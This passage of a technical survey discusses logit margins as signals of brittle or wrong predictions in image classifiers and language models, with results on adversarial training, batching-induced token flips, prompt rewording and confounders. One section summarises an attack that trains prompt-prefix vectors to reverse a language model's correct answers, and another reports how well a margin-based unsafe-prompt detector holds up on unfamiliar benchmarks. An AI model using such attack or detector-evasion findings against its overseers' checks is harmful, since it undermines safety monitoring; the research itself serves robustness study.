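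When the designers used the logit margin instead of the feature margin in the DARTS penalties, the classifier itself became less accurate. The lowest possible AURC rose from about 0.10% to 1.24%, which means that accuracy fell from roughly 95% to 85%. The actual AURC rose from 0.44% to 3.58%, and the designers concluded that the logit margin is unsuitable for selective classification. The loss of accuracy suggests another explanation for that rise, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the logit margin finds errors in a network with ordinary training, where Liang and colleagues found that it worked well.

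Both margins depend only on the logits and discard the rest of the feature geometry. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out the same limitation in softmax confidence.

### Why a large comparison favours softmax

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 confidence scores on four collections of small images, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on other images. With both networks, scores based on probabilities, including the highest softmax probability, were the best at finding wrong predictions on ordinary test images.

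Much of the apparent contradiction with the results for margins is about names. The scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call "margin-based" are the highest logit and Energy, a smooth approximation of the highest logit. Neither subtracts the second-highest logit. If the highest logit is 10, for example, the first score is 10 whether the second-highest logit is 9 or 2. Their 20 scores did not include the gap between the two highest logits. Liang and colleagues also found the highest logit and Energy poor at finding errors. On ordinary ImageNet images, the AURC was 4.57% for the highest logit and 6.90% for Energy, compared with 2.39% for the logit margin.

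The comparison also gave softmax better conditions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied temperature scaling to every logit-based score and chose the temperature that ranked errors best on held-out images, so softmax could get close to the logit margin's ranking whenever that ranking was better. By contrast, Liang and colleagues used the networks' original logits. None of the four collections was as large as ImageNet, where softmax has failed most clearly. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes, results in this field depend on both the classifier and the score.

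The best scores changed when the task was to detect images from outside the training classes. In the convolutional network, the highest logit and Energy did best on images fairly similar to the training data. On less similar images, the best scores included fDBD, which is based on distances to the decision boundaries in feature space. In the vision transformer, the best scores measured how badly a simplified model of the features reconstructed an image's features. These tests compared images from outside the training classes only with correctly classified images from within them, so they didn't measure how well a score finds errors on the latter. A score that is best at detecting unfamiliar images may therefore be a poor choice for finding mistakes on familiar ones.

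### Adversarial training and the ranking of errors

Flagging brittle decisions by logit margin requires an adversarially trained network, so it matters whether such training also helps reveal errors. Research from 2022 found that robust networks are less overconfident than ordinary ones. This makes their probabilities more believable, but it doesn't guarantee that ranking predictions by confidence separates right from wrong any better. If every confidence falls from around 99% to around 80% and the order stays the same, a user who rejects the least confident predictions would still reject the same ones.

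Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared the rankings of several adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. They ranked predictions by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Their main measure, AUGRC, is similar to AURC but divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. In the five-prediction example, it is 16%. For a classifier with error rate e:

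AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

The first term is the value for a perfect ranking, and the second is the penalty for ranking errors above correct predictions. Calculating the AUROC from the published accuracy and AUGRC with this formula separates the quality of the ranking from the number of errors. The next table gives the AUROC for networks trained with the benchmark's basic image augmentation, with wrong predictions as the positive cases. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

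| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| The same with weight perturbation | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
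| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

IKL-AT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, has the highest accuracy under attack but is worse at ranking errors than standard adversarial training. Averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT had higher accuracy (69.90% against 68.05%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00% against 7.85%). TRADES, which uses a similar penalty, also ranks errors worse than standard adversarial training. Sournac and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and error ranking across four kinds of image augmentation.

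EV-AT, the paper's own method, trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep these amounts stable under attack. It had the lowest AUGRC in the comparison. According to the table, this is mainly because it makes fewer errors than standard adversarial training, since the two methods rank their errors about equally well.

The AUROC values above 0.9 show that uncertainty can still separate right predictions from wrong ones under attack, so Sournac and colleagues' claim that it no longer does is too strong. But even a fairly small number of confident errors can severely limit how many predictions a user can accept. With three of the earlier methods, a user who set a risk limit of 5% could accept predictions for only 18% to 26% of the attacked images.

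The main comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training makes errors easier or harder to find. It also uses entropy, which can rank predictions differently from the logit margin. Still, it gives anyone choosing among robust networks a reason to measure how well each network's scores separate errors from correct predictions, because the network with the highest robust accuracy may not be the one whose errors are easiest to find.

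## Logit margins in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with each possible next token as a class. Given a text, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word fragments. Under greedy decoding, it adds the token with the highest logit to the text and repeats the calculation. The logit margin at each step is the gap between the two highest logits, which a user can also compute from the two tokens' log-probabilities.

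For a multiple-choice question, researchers often compare only the scores of the answer labels, such as A, B, C and D or "yes" and "no". The model then works like a classifier with a few classes, and the margin is the difference between the two highest scores.

### The stability rule

Suppose a disturbance such as rounding error moves no logit by more than δ. If the logit margin is above 2δ, the model's choice can't change. To prove this, let i be the chosen token and j any other, with logits z before the disturbance and z′ after it:

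z′ᵢ ≥ zᵢ − δ > zⱼ + δ ≥ z′ⱼ

The outer inequalities hold because no logit changes by more than δ. The middle one holds because zᵢ − zⱼ is at least the logit margin, which is greater than 2δ.

For example, suppose three tokens have logits 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0, so the margin is 0.8, and each logit can shift by at most δ. If δ is 0.3, the first token's logit can't fall below 4.7 and the second's can't rise above 4.5, so the choice can't change. If δ is 0.5, the first could fall to 4.5 while the second rises to 4.7, which would change the choice. But if both fell by 0.5, the gap would still be 0.8 and the choice would stay the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that the choice changes exactly when some rival gains more on the chosen token than the original gap between them.

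The factor of 2 can't be improved. Lowering the top logit by half the margin and raising the runner-up by the same amount always produces a tie. If we measure a disturbance by the largest change in any logit, the distance to the nearest decision boundary is therefore exactly half the logit margin. Every model is margin-consistent for disturbances applied directly to the logits, because they don't pass through the feature extractor.

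A change to the prompt does pass through the whole network, so the resulting δ is unknown and can differ from one prompt to the next. The margin is then a proxy again. A Lipschitz constant would bound δ, but such bounds tend to be loose. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much the log-probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound is very high because language models spread similar inputs apart internally instead of clustering them.

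### Token flips caused by batching

Servers usually process requests in batches. Greedy decoding should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but the answer can depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

Rounding can make two nearly tied tokens change places when the batch size changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, representable values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256. Adding the two ones first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. The order of additions in matrix multiplication software depends partly on batch size, so the same input can produce slightly different logits in batches of different sizes.

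Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this noise. They ran each text alone twice to check that the logits stayed the same, then ran it in a batch and compared the logits for the same tokens. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in the more precise float16 format, a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 predictions. All 62 had a logit margin below 0.05, compared with 4.3% of all predictions. The largest change in any margin was 0.086.

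The noise was exactly 8 times larger in bfloat16, which keeps three fewer binary digits. No predictions flipped in 32-bit arithmetic. Batch size, position in the text and the model's confidence had little effect on the typical size of the noise, but some combinations of text length and batch size removed it completely. Batching changed about 55% of the margins in texts of 256 tokens and none in texts of 512. A published flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the text length and batch size.

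In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) used the margin to decide which tokens to recompute with a slower method that always gives the same result. To choose a range of cutoffs to test, they measured the largest change in any logit and doubled it, following the 2δ rule. They then looked for the smallest cutoff that made every output identical to the reference.

| Model | Twice the largest measured change | Smallest sufficient cutoff tested | Tokens recomputed |
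|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.03 | 1.0 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 4.0 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.42 | 8.0 | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.26 | 4.0 | 15.1% |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.75 | 16.0 | 49.5% |

Some cutoffs had to be larger than the measurements suggested. On Llama-3.1-8B, a cutoff of 2.0 still left 1.7% of outputs different. The rule requires the true maximum δ, and a sample gives only the largest change seen so far, so this result is consistent with the rule. Chu and colleagues also measured changes only among the 50 highest logits, but in about 10% of DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B's flips, the competing token ranked below the top 50.

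Safe cutoffs also cause many false alarms. Only 0.48% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens flipped on the same maths problems, so at least 97% of the recomputed tokens would have stayed the same anyway.

### Training for fewer near ties

A model with fewer near ties should have fewer flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the relationship for independent, normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation σ in each logit:

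share of choices that flip ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Here ρ(0) is the density of logit margins near zero. Halving the number of near ties should therefore halve the number of flips, even if the noise stays the same.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near ties by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, m − logit margin)

The target m was 2Q, where Q is the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in bfloat16, Q was 0.375, so the target was 0.75.

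They define Q as a change in the margin, which already includes the movement of both logits, so a margin above Q is enough to withstand 99.9% of the measured changes. They justify the factor of 2 by saying that the top logit might fall by Q while the runner-up rises by Q, which would be correct if Q measured changes in single logits. A higher target may still work better in practice, because the penalty discourages small margins without ruling them out.

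Among five targets from Q/2 to 8Q, 2Q gave the best trade-off for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced the share of predictions with a margin below Q by 20.5%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.2%.

The researchers then tested six models, registering their predictions before training. They predicted that 2Q would be the best target if Q was smaller than the model's median margin, and that the method would fail otherwise. All six predictions were correct. They later tested two more models with ratios between those of the successes and the failures.

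| Model | Q divided by median margin | Expected best target | Actual best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 0.29 | 2Q | 2Q |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.38 | 2Q | 2Q |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.40 | 2Q | 2Q |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.50 | 2Q | 2Q |
| GPT-2-medium | 1.00 | Failure | 4Q |
| Pythia-410M | 3.13 | Failure | None |
| GPT-Neo-125M (later test) | 0.67 | 2Q | 2Q |
| DistilGPT-2 (later test) | 0.67 | 2Q | 4Q |

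If each of four targets had been equally likely to come out best, the chance of predicting the first six correctly would have been about 0.002. Qwen2.5-0.5B was also the model in the five-target comparison, so its prediction may not have been a real test. Without it, the chance is about 0.009. Later tests refuted the diagnostic anyway, because two models with the same ratio had opposite outcomes, which no cutoff can separate. All three failures were Pythia models or relatives of GPT-2, and the researchers can't explain why.

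They also measured the penalty's practical benefit on grade-school maths problems, using a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained to follow instructions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced flips from 197 to 128. The share of answers that changed when a problem was run in a batch of 32 instead of alone fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. These shares are high because answers averaged about 120 tokens and a single flip can change everything after it. If flips are independent, an average rate of one per 150 tokens would affect about 55% of answers of that length.

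Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at the same median margin as before, 0.125, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. The benefit also disappeared on programming tasks, so the training had not made the model more decisive in general.

### Correct but fragile answers

FragileFlow, the method of Li and colleagues, also trains models to have fewer small margins, but it is meant for disturbed inputs and takes account of which wrong answer is close. It calls a prediction correct but fragile if the true option leads by less than a buffer γ. Li and colleagues set γ to the 25th percentile of the margins on disturbed validation questions. The method works as follows:

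1. Disturb each training question, and compute the true option's logit minus the highest other logit, written Δ.
2. Give the question a weight of 1 / (1 + e^((Δ − γ)/κ)), where κ sets how sharply the weight changes. The weight is near 1 for wrong answers far from the boundary, one half at Δ = γ, and near 0 for answers with a clear lead.
3. For each true option j and wrong option i, average the weight times the probability of i over the questions whose answer is j. These averages form a matrix.
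4. Penalise the matrix's largest singular value, which is high when probability leaks in a consistent pattern, for instance from several true options to the same wrong one.

A further penalty discourages changes in the probabilities when the question and the model's trained parameters change slightly. The method's theory applies the 2δ rule to these parameter changes. If no option's score moves by more than γ/2, the margin can't fall by more than γ.

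Li and colleagues added FragileFlow to three existing training methods, using three language models and two multiple-choice question sets. They altered the test questions with typos, distracting text and format changes. The penalised quantity fell in all 18 comparisons. This alone is weak evidence of greater stability, because a model can also lower the penalty on correct answers by scaling up all its logits, which changes no answer.

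Accuracy on the worst class is a better test. It rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.7 points across all 18, while accuracy on undisturbed questions fell by at most 0.3 points. Many of the individual gains are smaller than the variation between training runs, but their direction is consistent. Because each class is an answer option, some of the gain may come from correcting a model's preference for certain answer labels.

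The method did little for image classifiers under attack. On three image datasets, average accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 changed by less than half a percentage point. On two of them, accuracy on the worst class stayed at or near zero.

### Margins and rewording

Several studies from 2026 found that small margins predict which answers will change when a question is reworded, but a large margin doesn't guarantee that an answer will stay the same.

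Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six models on 3,360 French questions before and after removing apostrophes, removing accents or adding typos. They sorted each model's correct answers by the difference between the two highest probabilities. In five models, the quarter with the smallest differences contained 83% to 97% of the answers that became wrong. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, that quarter contained 63% to 73%.

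With the heavier edits, Qwen3-8B got 115 questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly, and 99 of these were in the lowest quarter by margin. About 16% of the answers in that quarter became wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest. A small margin therefore indicates a much higher risk, though most flagged answers stayed correct.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a weaker but still useful signal in a medical setting. The study tested a model on yes-or-no questions about 861 chest X-rays, with about five rewordings of each question. It scored answers by entropy, which with two options ranks them exactly as the logit margin does. Entropy predicted which answers would change under rewording with an AUROC of 0.82, and 0.83 for a second model. Setting aside the fifth of questions with the smallest margins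 lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and roughly halved the share of answers that changed, to 5.7%.

This worked partly because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model to answer consistently, which cut the share of answers that changed under at least one rewording from 74% to 13%. As with brittle image classifiers, flagging is of little use if almost every decision is brittle.

Changing the order of the answer options gives similar results. Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. The gap between the two highest probabilities predicted which answers changed, with a median AUROC of 0.85.

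*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) came closer to an attack than these disturbances, which were not chosen to do as much harm as possible. Chen trained a sequence of vectors to reverse correct answers when placed before a logic problem. On new wordings and rephrased prompts, the learned sequences reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted answers in one Qwen model and 40% to 56% in a Gemma model. In two Qwen models, the original margin and the answer class together often predicted which answers would flip, but not how far their margins would move. The evidence about margins under attack is limited because the main test used only six logical forms for each kind of reversal.

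These four studies show that margins help predict particular kinds of change. They don't show that language models are margin-consistent, because none of them measured the smallest prompt change that would reverse each answer.

### Layer-by-layer margins for unsafe prompts

Researchers can also measure margins from a boundary that they draw inside the network. Geometry-Lite, described by Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, uses such margins to recognise unsafe prompts before the model answers. At every layer, it takes the internal representation of the prompt's last token and computes three margins between safe and unsafe:

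- the distance to the average unsafe prompt minus the distance to the average safe one;
- the same comparison using the eight nearest unsafe and eight nearest safe training prompts;
- the signed score from a linear boundary trained to separate the two groups.

A simple classifier then combines 39 summaries of these margins, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Nearly all of the useful information came from the position of the margins, and little came from how they changed from layer to layer.

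Sim and Park tested the method on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. They also trained it on six of the benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The table shows AUROC with unsafe prompts as the positive cases. The last column covers only the three benchmarks they had classed in advance as hard.

| Margins used | Same benchmarks | New benchmark | New hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
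| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Class averages | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 |

The class averages had the lowest AUROC of the four on familiar benchmarks but the highest on the hard new ones. The linear boundary separated the training prompts much more sharply than the class averages did, but it kept 31% of that separation on the hard new benchmarks, while the class averages kept about 95% of theirs.

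The loss is more serious at a fixed false alarm rate. With 5% of safe prompts flagged, the full method caught 75% of unsafe prompts from familiar benchmarks but only 29% from the hard new ones. Using the class averages alone caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts from the new benchmarks. Many of these prompts had margins that placed them among the safe ones, because the researchers had fitted the boundary to different prompts.

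## Unreliable predictions that keep a large margin

Like Sim and Park's safety margins, the margins of image classifiers can mislead. Sometimes the logit margin is large even though the input is close to the decision boundary. In other cases the input is far from the boundary, but the prediction is unreliable for a reason that no measure of that distance could reveal.

### Inputs far from the training data

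The egg-grading machine gave its largest margin to the ostrich egg, although it had never weighed anything similar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks also give large margins to inputs far from their training data.

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input multiplied by a growing number α eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes linearly with α, and the one with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. If the logit margin in a two-class network is 0.5α − 2, for example, it grows from 3 at α = 10 to 13 at α = 30, and the confidence rises from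 95% to 99.9998%. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

For almost every input, the distance to the boundary also grows with α. Even a perfectly margin-consistent network would therefore give these inputs a large margin, which is correct because no small change would reverse the decision. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because dividing the logits by a constant only raises the α needed to reach the same confidence.

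Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To see whether the problem still occurs, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. Networks trained on four different image collections were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. Real photographs of unfamiliar things produce less overconfidence. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on house numbers. Using confidence to separate the two gave an AUROC of 0.850, with house numbers as the positive cases.

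Their remedy adds noise images to the training data, alters each one slightly to raise the network's confidence, then penalises that confidence. This raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.981 without making the classifier less accurate. It did not improve the AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images (0.856 before and 0.852 after). The theorem also still applies, and noise images still reached 99.9% confidence, but at a median α of 45 instead of 8.

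### Training that discards the signs of a shift

Many classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this makes unfamiliar inputs especially hard to detect. All tissue slides share the features that distinguish them from satellite photographs, so those features don't help to tell one tissue from another. Keeping them doesn't reduce the training loss, and regularisation, which discourages unnecessary weights, tends to remove them. Yang and colleagues call the result domain-sensitivity collapse.

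Suppose a tissue classifier has three features, and its last layer uses only the first two. A tissue slide with features (4, 1, 0) and a satellite photograph with features (4, 1, 3) get identical logits. The third feature clearly marks the photograph as abnormal, but it doesn't affect the logit margin.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for two scores, the highest softmax probability and Energy. Their bound limits how far the scores of unfamiliar images can differ, as a distribution, from those of ordinary ones:

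difference in scores ≤ ‖W‖ × a + L × η × t

Here ‖W‖ is the most that the last layer can amplify a difference in features, and a is how much the two groups differ in the directions that separate the classes. In the remaining directions, η is how strongly the last layer responds and t is the typical size of the features. L is a constant of at most 2. A similar bound holds for the logit margin, because it too depends only on the logits. The bound is informative only if a is small, that is, if the unfamiliar images resemble ordinary ones in the features that the classifier uses. The theorem assumes this and doesn't show that it holds for real images.

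The table shows FPR@95 for a ResNet-50, averaged over eight image collections that each contain one kind of image. Unfamiliar images are the positive cases. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the class averages, allowing for the spread of the features in each direction.

| Score | Other kinds of image, ordinary training | Other kinds of image, teacher-guided training | New classes of the same kind, ordinary training | New classes of the same kind, teacher-guided training |
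|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis on the teacher's features | 1.1% | – | 81.2% | – |

After ordinary training, a softmax-probability threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images also flags half of the ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis score does much better, although the paper's theory predicts that distance scores will fail for the same reason. In 38 of 40 comparisons, unfamiliar images had larger feature components outside the class directions than ordinary images did, whereas the theory assumes that both have almost none. Ordinary training seems to have weakened this signal without removing it, and the last layer then passes little of it on to the logits. The features of a single-purpose classifier are therefore worth checking as well as its logit margin.

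Teacher-guided training tries to restore the lost features. The teacher is DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a wide variety of images. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, removes the directions that separate the classes, and trains the classifier to predict what is left, alongside its ordinary task. The teacher isn't needed after training. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved on most collections but fell by 4.1 points on photographs of yoga poses.

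A simpler remedy is to check what kind of image the input is before classifying it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with a pretrained network, and the teacher's 1.1% suggests it can work very well. But for new classes within the same kind of image, such as an unknown type of tissue, the teacher is worse than the classifier, and no method in the table has an FPR@95 below 59%.

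### Meaningful changes that leave the prediction the same

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer after a small change to its input, which is a mistake if the change alters the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that deep networks fail to respond to many changes that matter for their task. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss, which doesn't encourage a network to use all the label-relevant information in an image. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that robust networks are more prone to this failure than undefended ones.

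Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. They altered images, either automatically or by hand, so that people would read a different digit, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. With changes of up to 0.4 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and the manual one on 88%.

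They then tested a network with a formal guarantee. For 87% of test images, it was guaranteed to give the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones. People saw a new digit in 88% of the manually altered images, so a network that never changed its answer would match them on about 12%.

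The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the 0.4 limit allowed changes that turn one digit into another. If a change of size s alters an image's true label, a network that is robust at any ε above s must misclassify the altered image. The altered image may still be close to the boundary, because after a change of size d the guarantee ensures only a distance of 0.4 − d. The experiment therefore shows that a large margin around the original image can contain misclassified images, but it does not show that each of those images has a large margin.

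This problem should be rare at the usual limits on changes to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph with an ℓ2 change of 19, far more than researchers normally allow. They expect the problem to appear in photographs once networks become robust to much larger changes, and suggest that training on suitably varied images (data augmentation) could reduce it.

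### When the hospital outweighs the disease

A classifier can also make stable errors because it relies on a confounder, something that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data. If one hospital supplies most of the cancer slides and another most of the healthy ones, a network can learn to recognise the hospital's staining or scanner. It may then classify a healthy slide from the first hospital as cancer with such a large margin that no small change to the pixels would correct the prediction.

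Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, designed a different kind of margin to find networks at risk of this. They studied encoders, networks that turn a small tile of a slide into features for later use by a classifier. For each tile, they compute two average distances in feature space:

- T, to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals;
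- H, to the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital.

The margin, called CRoMa, is (H − T) / (H + T). It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when tiles that share only the hospital are closer than tiles that share only the diagnosis. A value of 0.20 means H is 1.5 times T.

The researchers tested 20 encoders (the table shows five) on 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue. They measured accuracy by predicting each tile's diagnosis from its nearest neighbours.

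| Encoder | Accuracy | Median margin | Share of tiles at or below zero | Average of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 98.6% | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

CONCH and Hibou-L are equally accurate, but the hospital outweighs the diagnosis for fewer than a quarter of tiles in one and nearly all tiles in the other. The median can also hide weak cases. Midnight-12k has a higher median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse lowest tenth. The average of the lowest tenth was negative in all 20 encoders, including on two other collections of tiles.

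Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' features while making hospital and diagnosis coincide increasingly often in the training data. Encoders with a higher median margin lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. This is good evidence that the margin shows which encoders make classifiers more likely to rely on a confounder. The researchers didn't measure logit margins, so we don't know how confident the classifiers were in the resulting errors.

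CRoMa can't replace the logit margin as a flag on new predictions, because computing it requires the tile's true diagnosis. It also requires a known, labeled confounder. It is mainly useful for choosing an encoder before deployment or finding groups of slides that need more training data.

### Changes that the margin does not measure

An input margin applies only to the kind of change used to define it. A four-by-four-pixel sticker covers less than 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change 48 values by their full range. That change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, and an ℓ2 size of about 6.9, about 14 times the usual limit of 0.5. Rotating an image slightly moves its edges, and where black meets white, a one-pixel shift can also change values by their full range. An image can therefore be robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and still get a different label after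 a small rotation or a sticker.

Blur and lighting changes can also exceed the limits. Some results on corrupted images suggest that the logit margin may still help with such changes, but neither its definition nor a high τ guarantees this. Ngnawé and colleagues restrict their claims to changes measured by ℓp norms such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Someone who expects blurred or rotated images can apply those changes to a sample and check whether the predictions that flip have small logit margins.

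The input margin also gives only the distance to the nearest unsafe point, not how much of the surrounding region is unsafe. Suppose two inputs, each consisting of two numbers, are both 10 units from the boundary, and disturbances can move them up to 20 units in any direction. If the boundary near the first input is a straight line, about 20% of the disc it can reach is unsafe. If the only unsafe area near the second input is a narrow wedge spanning 10 degrees as seen from the input, the share is about 2%. A random disturbance is therefore about nine times as likely to change the first prediction, even though both inputs have the same margin.

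Probabilistic robustness measures this share. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it as the probability that a classifier gives the correct label after a random change δ:

probabilistic robustness of x = P( ŷ(x + δ) = y )

The user has to choose how large the changes can be and how likely each one is. Replacing the true label y with the original prediction removes the need for labels, but like the input margin, this version can't detect wrong predictions that stay the same when the input changes.

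Robustness to attacks and robustness to random noise can differ greatly in high dimensions, as the earlier linear example shows. Its decision is brittle at 8/255, but random changes of up to 8 levels per value almost never reverse it. Which result matters depends on whether the concern is attacks or sensor noise.

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on 229 networks. Adversarial training usually improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, and often beat methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness. Those methods kept higher accuracy on clean images but gave less protection against attacks.

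Estimating the unsafe share for one input takes many forward passes. If 300 random changes all leave the prediction the same, the share is below 1% with about 95% confidence. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise the common practice of calling an input robust if its unsafe share is below some tolerance. The tolerance is hard to justify, and the user must also choose an acceptable chance of being wrong, because a finite sample cannot confirm the result with certainty. They propose a measure based on hypothesis testing instead. Ngnawé and colleagues consider it an open question whether a network's features could provide the unsafe share with as little computation as the logit margin needs to indicate distance.

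### Inputs that someone has altered

If someone alters an image by at most ε to change the prediction, the altered image is itself non-robust, because undoing the change restores the original prediction. A perfect measure of distance to the decision boundary would therefore flag the altered image, but the logit margin flags it only if the margin is small for that image.

The logit margin is small when the alteration stops at the boundary, where the two highest logits are tied. Ngnawé and colleagues checked this on the attacked images they had used to estimate the input margins. In the network MD0, 99% of these images had a logit margin of at most 0.06, while the cutoff for flagging was 11.04. The gap was smallest in CU80, where the corresponding figures were 1.32 and 2.02. The flag would catch at least 99% of these images in every network they list, but they don't list XU80 and DI0, the two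 on which the flag fails.

This result is little evidence of protection against a deliberate attacker, because FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A change that goes well past the decision boundary can give the wrong class a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues left the study of inputs designed to evade the flag to future research.

Results for confidence scores suggest that unreliable predictions can keep a large margin. In Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average confidence on attacked images was nearly 100%. Using low confidence to detect attacked images gave an AUROC of 0.034, which means that an attacked image nearly always received higher confidence than an ordinary one. Training on noise images raised the AUROC to 0.512, which is no better than chance.

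In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the kind of network for which the logit-margin flag is intended. The network classified 53.6% of attacked images correctly. The researchers then rejected the images with the lowest confidence, using a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions. This removed only 18% of the wrong predictions and raised accuracy on the remaining images to 57.2%.

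Rejecting predictions by their true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true label, would have worked much better. If a prediction has a confidence above ½, its true confidence is also above ½ when the prediction is correct, because the two are equal, and below ½ when it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1. Using this score instead would have raised accuracy on the remaining attacked images to 88.8% and removed about 86% of the wrong predictions, but computing it requires the true label.

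Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network to estimate the ratio of true confidence to ordinary confidence from the classifier's features, much as the pseudo-margin estimates distance. Multiplying the ordinary confidence by this estimate gives the rectified confidence. They prove that the two scores together separate right from wrong predictions under two conditions:

- the estimated ratio is within ξ/2 of the true one, for some ξ below 1;
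- the ordinary confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ).

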